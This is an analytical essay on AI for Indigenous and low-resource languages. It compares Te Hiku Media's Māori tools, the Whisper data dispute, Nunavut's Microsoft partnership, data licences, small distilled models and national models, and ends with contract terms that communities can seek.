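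In 2018, Te Hiku published an app to collect the recordings it needed to train speech recognition. Around the same time, Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered Māori academics and radio groups $45 an hour for recordings, and Te Hiku refused. *Indigenous data sovereignty in intangible cultural heritage governance* (Spano and Zhang, 2025) quotes Te Hiku's objection to such companies: "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

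The results seem good, though the published evidence is limited. Scoop (2024) reports 92 per cent accuracy for tools that transcribe Māori, comment on pronunciation and read text aloud, but a single figure is little evidence of how well they perform three such different tasks. Māori families use Te Hiku's online services every day, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but much of this use consists of listening to interviews and watching ceremonies, which does not require AI.

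### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model. It had learned from 680,000 hours of online recordings, of which 1,381 were in Māori and 338 in Hawaiian. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) set out Te Hiku's objections and asked where OpenAI had got the recordings and who had given it the right to build a model from them and release it openly. OpenAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

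The complaint about selling a language back to its speakers fits Lionbridge better than Whisper, which anyone can download for free. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. He objected that an organisation outside the Māori community had released a Māori speech model built on scraped data. According to a machine-written summary on Best of AI, Te Hiku found that further training made Whisper considerably more accurate in Māori, but for ethical reasons Te Hiku still would not deploy such a model.

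A later exchange on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed how little anyone can do after such a release. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell asked for a new version of Whisper trained without Māori. Another participant replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because no one else had the training data. He suggested changing a setting so that the program would never choose Māori as the language of a recording. This would stop one copy from transcribing Māori, but would not remove what the model had learned or affect other copies. Mahelona, who works at Te Hiku, said he was not asking for the recordings themselves: "we want to know what data was used, where it came from".

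OpenAI could answer that question without retraining a model. The answer would let Māori organisations check whether their broadcasts were in the training data and whether anyone had agreed to their use.

### Nunavut works with Microsoft

The Government of Nunavut, a territory in northern Canada where about 80 per cent of people are Inuit, chose to work with a large company. An earlier Microsoft project, completed in 2009, had produced Inuktitut versions of Windows and Office. The Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit language organisation, recorded existing words and created new ones for the project, such as *ikiaqqijjut* for the internet. But the programs never came into wide use. The centre's co-founder, Gavin Nesbitt, said he would not recommend such a project for a language without "spare capacity", because it can occupy the best language experts for months or years. That leaves them less time for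 storytelling and other work that keeps a language alive.

After ransomware disabled the government's computers in 2019, Microsoft helped rebuild them, and the partnership then extended to languages. Microsoft Translator added Inuktitut in January 2021 and later Inuinnaqtun, a related and more endangered language, with help from the Kitikmeot Heritage Society. It added a synthetic voice in December 2024. Microsoft reports that teachers now write report card comments in Inuktitut, which helps parents who speak no English. This is the company's own account, but it describes a use that reached families, which the earlier project apparently did not.

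Microsoft also describes a "community-owned translation memory", meaning a store of sentences with their translations. Spano and Zhang found it unclear how far Inuit own the data behind the translator, or how much say they have in what Microsoft does with it. Owning the stored sentences also does not by itself mean owning a model trained on them.

| What somebody has to control | Te Hiku | Nunavut |
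|---|---|---|
| Recordings and texts | Te Hiku holds its own | Microsoft says the community owns the stored translations, but wider rights are unclear |
| Model | Te Hiku | Microsoft |
| Price and terms | Te Hiku | Mainly Microsoft, within its agreement with the government |
| Corrections | Te Hiku | Speakers suggest them and Microsoft changes the model |
| Ending the service | Te Hiku, or a lack of money | Microsoft |

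Spano and Zhang see advantages in a partnership between a government and a company, because the government can oversee the company and make sure that public services use what it builds. They warn that Nunavut's example may be hard to copy, because few governments of countries or territories with a colonial history employ so many Indigenous people. They also want partnerships to treat Indigenous interests separately from the government's, and to build Indigenous control into contracts and software from the start.

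A government can depend on the company it is supposed to oversee. Nunavut relied on Microsoft to restore its computers, so it may find it hard to threaten to leave over language data. Its separate partnership with Meta on the same languages could improve its bargaining position if it can give both companies the same material.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, published in the journal *AI and Society* in May 2026, reviews projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut and finds both ethical failings and practices worth copying. It concludes that community control is vital for ethical AI and for meaningful language revival. The claim about revival is harder to support with four cases, because the languages start from different positions. Guaraní, for example, is one of the few Indigenous languages that experts do not consider endangered, so it may do better than Māori or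 Inuktitut regardless of who controls the software.

### How a data licence works

A data licence gives written permission to use recordings or texts under certain conditions. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* is named after the Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data must show that their project will directly benefit Māori, and whatever they make from it comes under the same licence. For example, a company could not use the recordings to make a Māori dictionary and then use that dictionary freely in a commercial chatbot.

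The Esethu Framework, an African licence, relies more on fees. Researchers get access and African-owned organisations may use the data commercially, but others must pay, according to *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025). The fees are meant to create lasting jobs for data collectors, who are often badly paid. This would work only if companies want the data enough to pay for it and cannot get similar data for free.

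A licence is easier to enforce against someone who has signed it than against a company that copies audio from the web without asking. Spano and Zhang explain that copyright can protect a recording, but usually not an oral tradition that many people have developed over generations. An outsider who writes down a story may own the copyright in that written version. No licence gives Te Hiku a right over the Māori language itself, so a company can train a model on Māori speech from other sources.

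The guardian also has to discover the breach. If a developer does not publish its sources, a broadcaster may never learn that its programmes were among them. If it did find out, it would need money for a lawsuit, perhaps in another country, against a company that might argue that the law allows training on copyrighted material.

Control over access may therefore protect recordings better than the licence does. Te Hiku also offers its tools online, so other developers can send in audio and get a transcript without receiving Te Hiku's recordings or model. But those developers then depend on Te Hiku, whose licence "will evolve as we see fit". Terms like this worry people when they come from a large company. Te Hiku Media says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* that its small team cannot answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities.

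### Open weights

A community that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or closes down. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An order like the one in June would have much less effect on a model that clinics already had on their own computers.

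Open release is dangerous for the people whose speech was used to train the model, as the Whisper dispute showed, so a community has a reason to keep its own adapted version private.

If the developer of an open-weight model stops releasing new versions, the community can keep using the ageing model but has to find its own engineers to maintain it. Microsoft has been adapting open-weight models to Inuktitut. This could leave Nunavut much less dependent on outside developers than an online translator does, provided its government receives the finished weights and has staff who can run them.

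### A small model for under $50

Small models are cheaper to train and can run on modest computers. Researchers have built a Māori synthetic voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, and it works without an internet connection. AfriBERTa, a 2021 model, was trained on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages. Tanner and Kerry report that versions of it later outperformed larger models at tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

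In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) made small general-purpose models for 54 languages for less than $50 each. A developer only has to supply the name of the language. A large "teacher" model then writes questions and answers in that language, translates up to 15,000 English conversations into it, and makes exercises from web pages written in it. This material trains a much smaller "student" model. At the prices Devine and colleagues give, generating the material costs $6 to $30 per language and training the student costs $1.30 to $6.50.

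The table shows how training changed the student's ChrF++ scores for translation.

| Language | Out of English, before | Out of English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 11.3 | 36.7 | 27.3 | 38.9 |
| Swahili | 20.1 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| Amharic | 1.1 | 8.4 | 18.8 | 31.6 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 36.5 | 53.5 | 51.1 |

The Māori model became far better at writing the language, but its score on a reading test rose only from 31.5 to 35 per cent, where guessing would score about 25. The Amharic model could still barely write Amharic, and performance in Bengali fell slightly because the student model was already fairly good at it. Native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and mostly preferred those from the newly trained model. These speakers were members of the research team,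 and nobody made this comparison for Māori.

Devine and colleagues call the results "data-sovereign". They are in the sense that people can use a small model on their own computer without sending their questions to a company. But the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and the student was IBM's Granite 4 Micro. The Māori model's gains in Māori came largely from the OpenAI model, along with any mistakes and foreign patterns in that model's Māori. A community that rejected Whisper because nobody had asked permission could make a similar objection to this model.

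OpenAI cannot withdraw a Kakugo model, since the teacher and student models both have open weights. The method therefore protects users from a service that suddenly ends, but the student still learns the language from machine-written text. It also fails for languages that the teacher cannot write, which include most endangered languages. Devine and colleagues chose most of their languages partly because each had at least 50,000 documents in a large web collection. They recommend working with speakers wherever possible, and speakers could replace some of the machine-written text with their own.

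### National models

A country can struggle to build a language model even though it has more money than a community of a few thousand people. In *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026), ten researchers and practitioners described the situation in Serbia. The country has two state supercomputers and Serbian has about 11 million speakers, but one team failed to get public funding in 2021 and 2022. National reviewers asked why anyone should develop resources for a small language when "everyone works in English". The team got funding in 2023.

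Serbian text is also scarce. One interviewee estimated that the largest openly shared collection contains 7 to 9 billion words of Serbian, while developers train English models on 3 to 14 trillion, about 330 to 2,000 times as many. Wars destroyed many Serbian books and manuscripts, and libraries later scanned some of what survived as images that a computer cannot search or learn from. Converting those scans into text would help whoever builds the model.

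The interviewees wanted a model trained in Serbia and running on Serbian computers, because public bodies have to protect confidential data. Running the model in Serbia protects the data, but a foreign open-weight model can also run there. Training from scratch needs a separate justification, such as better knowledge of Serbian history and dialects. The study cites 2019 research finding that models built for one language outperform multilingual ones. Models have changed so much since then that Serbia should compare a new model with an adapted foreign one before paying for the more expensive choice.

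Some national models are adapted from existing ones, which is cheaper than training a new model. Nigeria's N-ATLaS, which a company developed with the federal government, is a version of Meta's Llama 3. Nigeria can adapt it for local needs, but Meta, an American company, did the original training and most of the design.

### Sharing the work across Africa

Several countries or communities can share the cost of one team. If engineers and computers cost $1 million a year and serve 50 languages, the cost is $20,000 per language. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Chair recommends building on existing African projects and sharing resources instead of starting again for each language.

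The South African company Lelapa AI has built InkubaLM, a small model for languages including Swahili, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu. It has 400 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, whose published design it follows. Using this design creates little dependence on Meta, which cannot withdraw it. Tanner and Kerry nevertheless describe funding and scarce data as critical obstacles for such projects.

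A shared project can also create a new kind of dependence. Speakers of a small language may have no more influence over a team in another African country than over one in California, unless they have a vote on its priorities. The team is likely to spend more time on Swahili, which has far more users.

### When dependence is worth its price

Microsoft's supporters could reply that an Inuktitut-speaking parent who can read a report card today is better off than one who waits ten years for an Inuit-owned model. This argument is persuasive when the service is useful, people can manage without it if it stops, and the company has not taken anything irreplaceable. Independent countries make similar bargains. In 2023, Iceland worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, although a foreign company would own the result.

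Local control can also fail. Te Hiku's language technology project began seven years of state funding in 2020, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, so the grant should end in about 2027. If nothing replaces it, Māori may own a model that nobody has time to maintain. Even Te Hiku still depends on foreign companies for chips.

Staff usually cost more than computing. A part-time engineer on $40,000 a year would cost 800 times as much as a $50 Kakugo model. Nesbitt's warning about experts' time also applies, because a community that builds everything itself will probably need more of that time than one that works with a company. If the only person who can run the model also teaches the children, the community may be better off buying the software and letting her teach.

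A community can accept an online game that might disappear next year, but it should be less willing to depend on a company for essential services. A clinic needs another way to talk to patients if the company's service ends, and an archive needs a copy of its recordings that the company does not hold.

### Terms to ask for

FPCC (2026), the First Peoples' Cultural Council, advises communities not to rush into partnerships and to decide what they want before choosing AI. FPCC's *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* comes with ten questions for technology companies about data sovereignty. The cases above suggest several terms that would reduce the risk:

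- **Data.** The community owns its recordings, texts and corrections, and the company regularly gives it a complete copy in a common format.
- **Use.** The company uses the data only for the purposes in the contract. It does not imitate the voice of a living person without that person's consent, or of someone who has died without the consent of the family.
- **Records.** The company tells the community which of its data went into each version of the model. If the community withdraws something, the company leaves it out of the next version.
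- **Weights.** The community receives a copy of the adapted model that it may run and change. If the company refuses, an independent organisation holds a copy and hands it over if the service ends.
- **Changes.** The company gives a year's notice before it ends the service or raises the price. Speakers test each new version before the old one goes.
- **Errors.** The company fixes serious mistakes by an agreed deadline and pays the speakers who find and check them.
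- **Disputes.** A body that represents the speakers can enforce the contract itself, without waiting for the government to act, and can do so in a court it can afford to use.

Te Hiku's agreement with RNZ already bars anyone from rebroadcasting or reusing the material except as the two have agreed. It also provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

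A promise of a year's notice would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order the same evening. Only a working copy outside the company's control protects against such an order. An unused copy can also fail, for instance because nobody remembers how to start it. The community should therefore switch to it for a day each year and check whether people can still do their work.

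A community of 2,000 speakers may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms. Several communities could negotiate together, or a government could refuse to buy language software from any company that does not offer them. If the company will agree to only one term, the community should ask for a copy of its data, which it can use to start again with another developer.
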